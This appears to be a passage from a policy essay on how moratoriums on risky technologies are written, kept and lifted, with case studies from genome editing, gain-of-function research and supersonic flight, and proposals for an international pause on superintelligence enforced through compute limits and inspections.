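CBS and Quinnipiac both let people choose between stopping, slowing down, carrying on and speeding up, but 55 per cent chose stopping or slowing down in the CBS poll and 77 per cent did in Quinnipiac's. Sampling error alone can't explain a gap that large. A week's news or different survey methods may explain part of it, but Quinnipiac also gave people a reason to stop. The phrase "until their safety can be evaluated" makes a halt sound short and sensible, though it leaves out who would do the evaluating and how long they would take.

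Support for a pause looks weaker when the question mentions benefits. In mid-September, the polling firm Public First asked over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries whether AI development should pause to reduce the risks, because AI is good enough now, or continue because of the benefits. Between 45 and 51 per cent chose the pause and 31 to 40 per cent chose to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In the United States, 48 per cent chose the pause, 31 per cent chose to continue and 22 per cent were undecided, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll did not offer the option of slowing AI down without stopping it, so some of the 48 per cent might not support a halt.

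Public First also asked about the usual argument against a pause, that other countries would get ahead. Majorities in several countries said it was acceptable for their own country to fall behind if that meant a safer approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

The most reliable result is that hardly anyone wants AI to develop faster. In the five American polls, between 1 and 8 per cent did, however the pollsters worded the question. It is much less clear from the polls how many people would support a halt, and they provide little evidence about the rest of the world. The six countries in the Public First survey have about 8 per cent of the world's population. Gallup found that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Someone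 can like AI and still want a pause, but it would be rash to assume that people in Lagos or Jakarta agree with people in London.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose consulting the world through a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

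Some argue that the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, resembles a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose a slowdown that everyone joins is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company with one rival should slow down if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the rival will. With four rivals who decide independently, it has to be about 88 per cent sure of each.

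In such a game, companies need reassurance more than punishment. Landemore and Tang say reassurance requires verification and a witness every side trusts. Evaluators who are hired by a company and apply its own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government, but an independent assembly might.

But if racing while everyone else held back were worth 12 instead of 6, a company would race even when certain that its rivals would slow down. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, suggests that he sees the contest this way. If he does, an assembly could still put political pressure on him, but reassurance that rivals would slow down would not by itself change his choice.

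Consulting the public can be slow, as Landemore accepts in an essay from August, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She proposes a consultation in three tiers. The first would use chatbots, which already reach hundreds of millions of people, to draft a set of principles within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online. The third would involve national assemblies and, where possible, referendums, followed by a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier versions.

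Some tasks do not suit a citizens' assembly, even one that can meet quickly. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that citizens are poorly placed to diagnose a technical failure or choose an emergency response, and that telling them the details could spread dangerous information. An assembly could instead decide in advance which events should trigger a halt, and leave the response to officials.

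Legitimacy is harder to establish. An assembly of 10,000 would include about one in every 800,000 people worldwide, and Tang has pointed out, in remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that most people would not have been invited. Landemore grants that a chatbot consultation would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That reply is weak because those corrections often took more than a century, and an irreversible mistake with AI might leave no time for one.

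The result would also not be binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades, but companies will set the pace of frontier AI within years.

The first tier is also open to manipulation, since AI companies would own the systems used to question people and summarise their answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average respondent and understated the differences between cultures. She suggests using several models and having people check the results, but a few companies would still control all the models. The later tiers avoid most of this problem, though whoever writes their briefing materials could still influence the participants.

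### What "strong public buy-in" could mean

The 2025 statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition it proposes, and a genome-editing summit in 2015 asked for "broad societal consensus". Neither included a way to measure public agreement.

Any threshold for public support also needs a default for when neither side reaches it. In the Public First poll, 48 per cent of Americans wanted a pause and 31 per cent wanted to continue, so neither side had a majority. Development would therefore stop if it needed majority support, but would continue if a pause needed majority support. When the danger is irreversible, it makes sense to require support for going ahead, since people who refuse can change their minds later. One workable rule would require 60 per cent support in two surveys a year apart, with wording that both sides had accepted beforehand.

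The result depends as much on which countries are counted and how they are weighted. China and India have more than a third of the votes if every person counts equally, but only two of nearly 200 if every country does. A test that counts only the countries able to build superintelligence would leave out most of the people superintelligence could kill.

Majorities can also consent to risks that fall on somebody else. When a danger falls mainly on one group, as the Saami Council feared when Harvard planned its balloon flight, that group has a good claim to a veto. Giving everyone a veto is unworkable when the whole world shares the risk, because any one person could block a decision. The British jury handled its minority better, by recording the objection and asking for strict limits that partly addressed it.

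People who would die waiting for a delayed technology are a small minority in any poll, so healthy people will usually outvote them. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a newsletter article hostile to any slowdown, asks whether a committee would tell a man with advanced cancer that his treatment was now banned. A pause on superintelligence would leave specialised medical AI alone, but some patients may need a cure that only superintelligence could deliver in time. These patients can't have the final say, because everyone else would share the risk, but pollsters could report their answers separately so the majority would know what it was asking of them.

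Some people doubt that any technology could pass such a test. A reader of *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, asked whether fire, cars or mobile phones ever had, and feared that the condition was an excuse to block AI more or less forever. People consented to most of those technologies by buying them, which is reasonable when anyone who refuses can avoid most of the danger. But the reader is right that a condition no technology could meet would amount to a permanent ban. Whoever sets the threshold should be able to name a technology that would have met it. Mitochondrial donation may be one, since three-quarters of the British MPs who voted on it supported it.

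### Signs that a consultation is failing

If organisers consult people after the decision, the answers can't change it. A simple check is to ask the organisers, before the first meeting, which decision is still open and what they will do if the public says no. Even an early consultation may have no lasting effect. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on those principles. Yet Landemore complains that a small internal team, with advice from outside experts and the model itself, wrote the constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026.

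Open invitations attract people with strong views. Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops in 2003 drew about 37,000 feedback forms, and respondents were much more hostile to the crops than the general public was. Another shortcut is to have AI models imitate citizens. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes criticism of this practice as a substitute for real participation.

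Polls are unreliable when respondents have never thought about the question, because many will answer anyway. When George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. Pollsters can test for this by asking again with more detail. In an older American poll described in *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, adding detail raised support for speeding up AI from 8 to 15 per cent, but support for slowing it down stayed at 72 per cent. This suggests that many of those who wanted to slow it down had a settled view. A poll on mirror life would probably be less reliable, since few people outside the field have heard of it and most would be reacting to the pollster's description.

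## Writing conditions for reopening a route

People who agree that a route is not ready can mean different things by "not yet". One may expect the moratorium to end after a successful safety test, another only after a public vote. A written moratorium has to settle six points.

| Point to settle | Choices | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | A whole field, or one dangerous step | A wide ban is harder to evade, while a narrow one forgoes less and wins more support |
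| What stays allowed | Nothing, contained research, or small trials by permit | A full halt is easy to police, but research may be the only way to meet the exit condition |
| Exit condition | A measured result, a finished procedure, or a judgement | Outsiders can check a result, officials can always finish a procedure, and a judgement can cover ethics |
| Who decides | Developers, a regulator, an independent panel, or a legislature | Developers know the most but gain from a yes, while a legislature knows less but answers to voters |
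| Work in the meantime | Whatever researchers choose, or funded tests | Free choice costs the government nothing, but researchers may study something else |
| Date | None, a review, or automatic expiry | A ban without a date is stable, a review prompts a decision, and expiry makes supporters of the ban argue for it again |

The text also has to say who must prove what, because whoever bears the burden of proof loses if no evidence turns up. Drug companies bear it for new drugs, which works because they own the drug and can pay for trials. If nobody owns a technology, there may be nobody to pay for the tests, and the pause continues by default. A government can then fund the tests. It can also split the burden by requiring developers to produce specified results and requiring the panel to name the missing evidence if it still refuses to lift the pause.

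Review and expiry differ most when people disagree. Suppose that at each review there is a 40 per cent chance of a majority for keeping the moratorium, a 40 per cent chance of a majority for ending it, and a 20 per cent chance of no majority. A moratorium that continues until a majority ends it then has a 22 per cent chance of surviving three reviews (0.6³), compared with 6 per cent (0.4³) for one that expires unless a majority renews it.

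Automatic expiry suits a ban when people could still correct the damage from ending it too early. It is a bad choice for a route that could cause extinction, because a busy legislature could permit that route by failing to vote.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that later generations inherit the change. It became a practical possibility after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to cut DNA at a chosen place.

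The scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. In its statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organising committee said that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The 2025 superintelligence statement repeated this two-condition form.

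Much of this was well designed. The committee left researchers free to edit embryos in the laboratory, and it treated the editing of body cells, which children don't inherit, as ordinary medicine. It also named the main technical problems, including unintended mutations and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. But it set no threshold for either problem and didn't say who would decide when society had agreed. It wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis" but gave no date. The committee also asked the academies to create a permanent international forum. The Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015) reports that the academies' presidents welcomed the call to go on leading a global discussion, but leading a discussion doesn't give anyone the power to rule that a condition has been met.

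The American academies began their own study at the summit, and their report of February 2017 was more permissive. It would allow clinical trials for serious diseases if, among other criteria, there was no reasonable alternative, the edit produced a version of the gene already common in healthy people, and doctors followed the children for generations. A different committee wrote this report, which asked for continuing public involvement but no longer made broad consensus a condition, even though nobody had shown that society agreed.

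In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui claimed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). His experiment failed even the looser criteria of 2017. The father carried HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The edits did not match the natural protective variant, and at least one twin appeared to be a mosaic. A reviewer could have checked all of this before the pregnancy, but nobody with the power to stop him checked it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

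He had announced the births just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) still called clinical trials too risky but said it was time to define a path towards them.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists published the best-designed proposal in *Nature*. They included the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 committee on recombinant DNA. They asked governments to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, any country could decide for itself to allow clinical use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, and determined that its citizens broadly agreed. The proposal specified whose agreement counted and who would judge it, but not how to measure it. Governments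 did not adopt the proposal.

In September 2020, an international commission made the safety condition testable by saying that edited embryos should have no more new mutations than comparable unedited ones, and no mosaicism from the editing. It would limit the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of otherwise having a healthy child genetically related to both of them.

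Once a condition is testable, people can work out how much evidence it requires. If 300 edited embryos in a row have no harmful change, a regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would have one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a storage tank at Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, holding four tubes with room for ten embryos each. If researchers edited forty embryos and found no harmful changes, the true rate could still be 7 per cent.

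A third summit, in London in 2023, again found that neither the safety standards nor the rules for governing heritable editing were in place. In May 2025, three organisations that represent scientists and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Another of the three, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (2025), lists their grounds as weak evidence of safety, few cases that need editing while other therapies advance, and no global ethical consensus. Some of their members develop those other therapies, so the organisations have an interest in favouring them, though their view may be right. *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*, published by BioNews, notes that the call has no legal force.

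It is easy to check whether ten years have passed, but that doesn't show that embryo editing is safe. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against any use for "at least the next 10 years", which would already push the end date from 2035 to 2036. Because "at least" makes ten years a minimum, the moratorium would have no fixed end.

Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that were reportedly interested in using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie launched Origin Genomics. In a press release, Origin Genomics promises to advance "only when safety thresholds are met" but doesn't give the thresholds, so the company would set them itself and decide when it had met them. Preventive has raised $30 million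 and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze.si's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian article that relays British and American reports. Its founder promises to publish the results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials.

American law stops these companies from starting a pregnancy in the United States. Since 2015, a sentence in Congress's yearly spending bills has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to do so. The ban expires unless Congress renews it each year. A House subcommittee dropped the sentence in 2019, but members restored it within weeks. The yearly deadline has rarely led to a real debate, because the sentence passes as part of a much larger bill.

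| Condition | Where it appears | Could anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|
| No more new mutations than in unedited embryos | 2020 commission | Yes, by sequencing edited embryos |
| No mosaicism from editing | 2020 commission | Partly, because checking every cell destroys the embryo |
| No good alternative for the couple | 2017 report, 2020 commission | Yes, one couple at a time |
| No harm in later life or to descendants | Part of "safety" in 2015 | Only after births |
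| Broad societal consensus | 2015 summit, 2019 proposal | No, because nobody chose a measure |
| Ten years have passed | 2025 call | Yes, but it is no evidence of safety |

Embryo research has already produced evidence on the first of these. In June 2026, ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a version of CRISPR that changes single letters of DNA, fixed some mutations in human embryos and created others. The route is still premature on that evidence, and researchers could find this out without anyone becoming pregnant. Work on consensus has produced no comparable result. The Global Observatory for Genome Editing ended a summit in May 2025 by calling for a charter on technology and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025). A charter might guide the discussion, but a regulator could not use it to determine when the discussion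 had reached agreement.

### The American pauses on gain-of-function research

The United States has twice suspended funding for gain-of-function research on germs. The first pause began in October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It covered work likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading through the air.

The government also assigned work for the pause. It asked an advisory board for recommendations, paid a consulting firm to analyse the risks and benefits, and had the National Academies hold two public meetings. NIH stopped 21 projects but later exempted ten of them. The board reported in May 2016. In December 2017, NIH lifted the pause and added an extra review for grants that proposed making viruses more dangerous, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017)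 reported.

This pause ended because officials had finished a procedure, not because anyone had shown that the experiments were safe. That made the exit condition achievable, and the pause lasted only about three years. But people still disagreed about the danger. The new reviewers met in private and considered only a handful of projects, which gave outsiders little reason to change their minds.

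In May 2024, the government published a broader replacement policy, due to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, expected that institutions would have to evaluate many more projects under it. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH suspended the funding "at least until" officials had implemented a new policy, according to the notice reproduced in the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion article that favoured strict rules, criticised the continued lack of a new policy. The White House approved one on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the September 2025 deadline.

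The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as a germ that spreads more easily, if the effect on society could be severe. An independent panel reviews projects that only might have such an outcome. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

Researchers bear the burden of proof under this policy. They must state in writing whether their work falls under the definitions, and they can lose up to five years of federal funding for a false statement. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the projects researchers have declared outside the rules. It should answer within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and must report publicly each year. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting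 it.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promises to lift the suspension once agencies have issued guidance and set up the panel, which can then consider the paused projects. The panel was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November. Only the government can take these steps, so researchers with paused projects can't make the suspension end sooner, and the policy sets no penalty for officials who miss the deadlines. In September 2026, sixteen months after the order, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused.

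CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the categories too broad. Its chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The society represents the researchers who would lose funding, but its point about breadth is reasonable. The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, whereas the new definitions cover any biological agent. A broad definition covers dangers that a list would miss, but it also suspends more research, so each month that the panel is late does more harm.

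### Pauses that ended and pauses that hardened

The record gives some support to people who fear that a pause will become permanent.

| Halt | What would end it | Who could bring that about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trials of pig tissue in patients, 1997 | A way to test patients for pig viruses | The companies running the trials | Over within months |
| Animal-to-human transplants in Australia, 2004 | A review after five years | The national medical research council | Over in 2009 |
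| American gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new review policy | The government | Over in 2017 |
| Overland supersonic flight in the United States, 1973 | No stated condition | Nobody in particular | Proposal to end it in 2026 |
| Growing genetically modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | A date five years away | Parliament, by not renewing it | At least four extensions |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Federal approval of a way to dispose of the waste | The federal government, not California | Still in force almost fifty years later |
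| Commercial whaling, 1986 | A scientific review, then a three-quarters vote | Member states | Still in force |

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs or tissue into people, shows how a halt can end. In 1997, researchers in London found that viruses carried in pig DNA could infect human cells in a dish, so a patient might catch a new virus and pass it on. American regulators stopped the trials until companies could test patients for such viruses. A later study of 160 people who had received living pig tissue found no infection.

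Still, the field lost years. The drug company Novartis closed its British xenotransplantation subsidiary in 2000, though the rejection of pig organs was at least as large a problem as the viruses. Other companies rebuilt the skills, partly through gene editing, and trials of pig kidneys began in 2025. The fear of infection was also reasonable. The first patient to receive a gene-edited pig heart died in 2022, two months after the transplant, and doctors found a different pig virus that screening had missed.

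The supersonic ban lasted much longer because nobody had the job of ending it. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the history. Regulators in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom or monitor booms well enough to enforce one, so they banned supersonic speeds instead. They said that planes might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, which implied a condition for lifting the ban, but they set no threshold or date. The FAA asked for information about noise rules for future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits for take-off and landing in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research.

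Special permits for test flights kept the research possible. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a small aircraft faster than sound over the Mojave Desert and reported that no audible boom reached the ground. In June 2025, the president ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days, according to DLA Piper (2026), but the FAA did not issue a proposal until July 2026. The proposal would allow any flight whose boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The ban was still in force while the FAA took comments, and in *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, Beveridge & Diamond expected environmental groups to oppose the change.

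A duty to review is not enough if the people who decide would rather wait. Suppose that lifting a ban carries a 2 per cent chance of a scandal during an official's four-year term, while the benefits take ten years to arrive. The official would risk blame for a decision that a successor would get credit for, so each official has a reason to leave it to the next. Each delay also looks minor. In the earlier drug example, one more year without the drug meant an expected 3,000 lives lost, but twenty such years would mean 60,000.

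Even a ban that expires automatically can be renewed despite reassuring evidence. During Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops, the government paid for a research programme on them, which reported in 2012 that it had found no special danger to health or the environment. Parliament kept extending the moratorium anyway. Because it would otherwise have expired, its supporters at least had to win a vote each time, whereas opponents of California's nuclear law have never been able to demand such a vote.

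The whaling moratorium has lasted for a different reason. The member states' scientists produced a method for setting safe catch limits, and the states accepted it in 1994, but they never agreed on the inspections to go with it. By then many of them opposed whaling for ethical reasons, and no catch limit could resolve that objection. A halt that lasts because people have changed their minds about the goal is not a failure, but they should say that the goal has changed and call the halt a permanent ban.

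Seven cases chosen for their contrast cannot show how often pauses become permanent. Demand also matters, since patients and companies pressed for pig organs much harder than anyone pressed for modified crops in Switzerland. But in each of the three halts in the table that have ended, a particular body had a definite task, which was to develop a test, write a review policy or carry out a review after a set period. Switzerland's parliament had a deadline too, so a definite task does not guarantee that a halt will end.

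### A model clause

Suppose a company designs a soil microbe that makes fertiliser from air and spreads from field to field by itself. Farmers would save money and energy, but nobody could recall the microbe if it damaged wild plants or polluted rivers. A parliament that decides the microbe is not yet ready could pass the following.

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody may release outdoors an engineered microbe that makes fertiliser and can reproduce in soil. | The clause names properties instead of a product. |
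| 2. Research in sealed greenhouses may continue, as may the sale of versions that cannot reproduce. | Researchers can gather evidence, and farmers get part of the benefit. |
| 3. A developer may apply for a trial after testing 3,000 sealed containers of soil. In each one, every engineered microbe must die within 60 days after staff withdraw a nutrient it needs. | If all 3,000 pass, the true failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. |
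| 4. A public laboratory runs the tests, the government pays for them, and the laboratory publishes every result. | The work happens even if no company wants to pay, and nobody can hide failures. |
| 5. A panel of soil scientists, ecologists and doctors with no stake in the product rules within 180 days. If it refuses, it must name the missing evidence. | Specialists judge the facts, and a refusal tells the developer what to do next. |
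| 6. If the panel approves, parliament votes on a trial in at most ten fields on one island. | Elected members decide whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk. |
| 7. The panel reviews clause 3 every four years. If it is six months late, any citizen may ask a court to order the review. The ban continues until parliament lifts it. | A mistaken release might be irreversible, so the ban has no automatic expiry, and the court prevents neglect. |

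If each field had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of failure as a container, a trial in ten fields would carry about a 1 per cent chance of an escape. Use in 10,000 fields would make an escape almost certain, which is why passing the test in clause 3 leads only to a trial. A field also holds far more microbes than a container, so a resistant mutant has more chances to appear. Before parliament passed the clause, the panel would have to say how large the containers must be for the test to be informative. If no practical size were large enough, nobody could properly test the condition in clause 3, and parliament would need a different one.

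## Keeping a pause in force among rivals: the case of superintelligence

A parliament that bans a soil microbe can send police to any company that releases it, but no authority can force the United States and China to keep a pause on superintelligence. Each country would keep the pause only as long as it preferred doing so to breaking it and believed that the other did too.

### The race incentive

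Suppose, as in the earlier stag-hunt example, that two countries each get 10 if both keep a pause. Each gets 6 if both race, and a country that pauses while the other races gets nothing. A country that races alone gets 12, because it gains an advantage over its rival.

In the last two columns of the table, both governments also believe that a race by either country carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, an outcome worth −20 to everyone.

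| A country's choice | No danger, rival pauses | No danger, rival races | 10% danger, rival pauses | 10% danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Race | 12 | 6 | 8.8 | 3.4 |

If racing carried no danger, each country would do better by racing whatever its rival did, so both would race and get 6 instead of the 10 they would get from a shared pause. Once the risk exceeds about 6 per cent, racing alone is worth less than a shared pause, so neither country gains by cheating. A country should still race if it expects its rival to, and in this example it should pause only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will pause too.

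The payoffs are illustrative, but they show how much the pause depends on the two governments agreeing about the danger. If one of them puts the risk at 1 per cent, it still gains by cheating, and the other has reason to expect it to cheat.

Inspections can make up for a lack of shared fear. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a cheat before it gains anything, and its rival races too once the cheat is caught. Leaving out the danger of superintelligence itself, cheating is worth 12 − 6p on average, which makes it worse than pausing once p exceeds a third. If racing alone were worth 40 instead of 12, because superintelligence would let its owner dominate everybody else, p would have to exceed 88 per cent.

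In an article in Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that states play this game repeatedly, so a state that cheats may lose more from the collapse of the agreement than it gains at first. Their argument holds for most treaties, but it fails if a state can build superintelligence and win outright before anyone notices. It therefore depends heavily on how long a secret project would take.

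If a pause starts late, there is less time to notice a rival breaking it. The post *AI breakout time* points out that getting from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous system will be faster than getting from 60 to 80, because existing models already speed up work on their successors.

### The unilateralist's curse

A pause can also fail without rivalry, because one mistaken developer can break it, as in the earlier example of ten developers. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning actors each estimate the value of a project that any one of them could carry out alone. Their estimates contain random errors, and each goes ahead if its estimate is positive, so the most optimistic actor decides for everybody.

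Suppose a project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer wrongly judges the project worthwhile 16 per cent of the time. With five independent developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. With ten it is 82 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. If the true value is −2, each developer makes the mistake only about 2 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty goes ahead is still 37 per cent.

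Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg advise each actor to be more cautious than it would be if it relied only on its own estimate. In the example with a true value of −1, five developers would bring the group's risk back to 16 per cent if each went ahead only when its estimate was above about 0.8. If they voted instead, and three of the five had to agree to go ahead, the chance of a mistake would fall to 3 per cent.

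Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If a project is truly worth 1, each member wrongly rejects it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody blocks it is 29 per cent with two members and 82 per cent with ten. A treaty that required unanimous consent to end a pause would have this problem.

Few organisations can build frontier AI, but a pause has to include nearly all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for matching the best models of 2025, and nobody knows how far beyond those models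 superintelligence is.

### Five proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 sets conditions but does not specify how to put them into effect. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports the statement, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles modelled largely on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would govern through a council that decides unanimously. A technical body would track chips, supervise training and carry out inspections. Members could impose sanctions on a state that tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the facility involved.

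*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, presents a recommendation as a story. The research group is headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Under the plan, the United States and China would set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They would then use those systems for up to ten years to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

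Plan A avoids a longer halt mainly because agreements between rivals tend to collapse. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, points to the START nuclear treaties in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). They lasted a few decades, but Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine in 2023 and the last one expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

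In autumn 2026, a group of researchers including the three Berkeley professors proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for less than any of these. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

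| Proposal | What stops | What stays allowed | Exit condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | All other AI | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | None given |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence or defeats inspection | Existing models, narrow uses such as medical diagnosis, small training runs | A unanimous decision by the council | Chip tracking, inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
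| Plan A | Training above a shared, rising ceiling | Training below it, in data centres that both sides audit | Near-certainty that AI is safe, expected around 2040 | Joint control of the chip supply, mutual audits |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models | Running approved models, and perhaps declared research at shared sites | None given | Control of chip factories, their machines and their materials |
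| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Everything | None needed | None yet, since the request is for tools |

### Limits on computing power

Software is easy to copy and hide, so the detailed proposals control hardware instead. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the pro-halt book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that building a second supply chain would probably take over a decade, even for an advanced country.

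The MIRI draft measures a training run by its number of arithmetic operations. Developers would have to report any run above 10²² operations and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ operations to train a finished model further. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times the 10²⁴ limit to train. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

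The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move it to a monitored site. A cluster just within that limit, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only six months to reach 10²³ and 18 days to reach 10²². At those lower levels, the draft relies on people obeying the law and on whistleblowers reporting those who don't.

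Governments would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for the huge amounts of electricity that large data centres use. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5 per cent of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

Even a small missing share could matter. If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 150,000. The Berkeley professors say a cheat would have to run "hundreds of thousands" of chips for months or years to go well beyond current frontier models, and 150,000 is not far below that. The people who wrote Plan A had different intuitions about secret projects, and *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about their estimates.

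New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only two would cap production.

Inspectors then have to tell whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It lists several methods. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or repeat a declared computation elsewhere to see whether the result matches. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Barnett notes that switching them off would end the income from running existing models and make restraint much more costly.

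Some of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years. Devices inside the chip that would enforce a limit are further off. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes them as mostly policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build.

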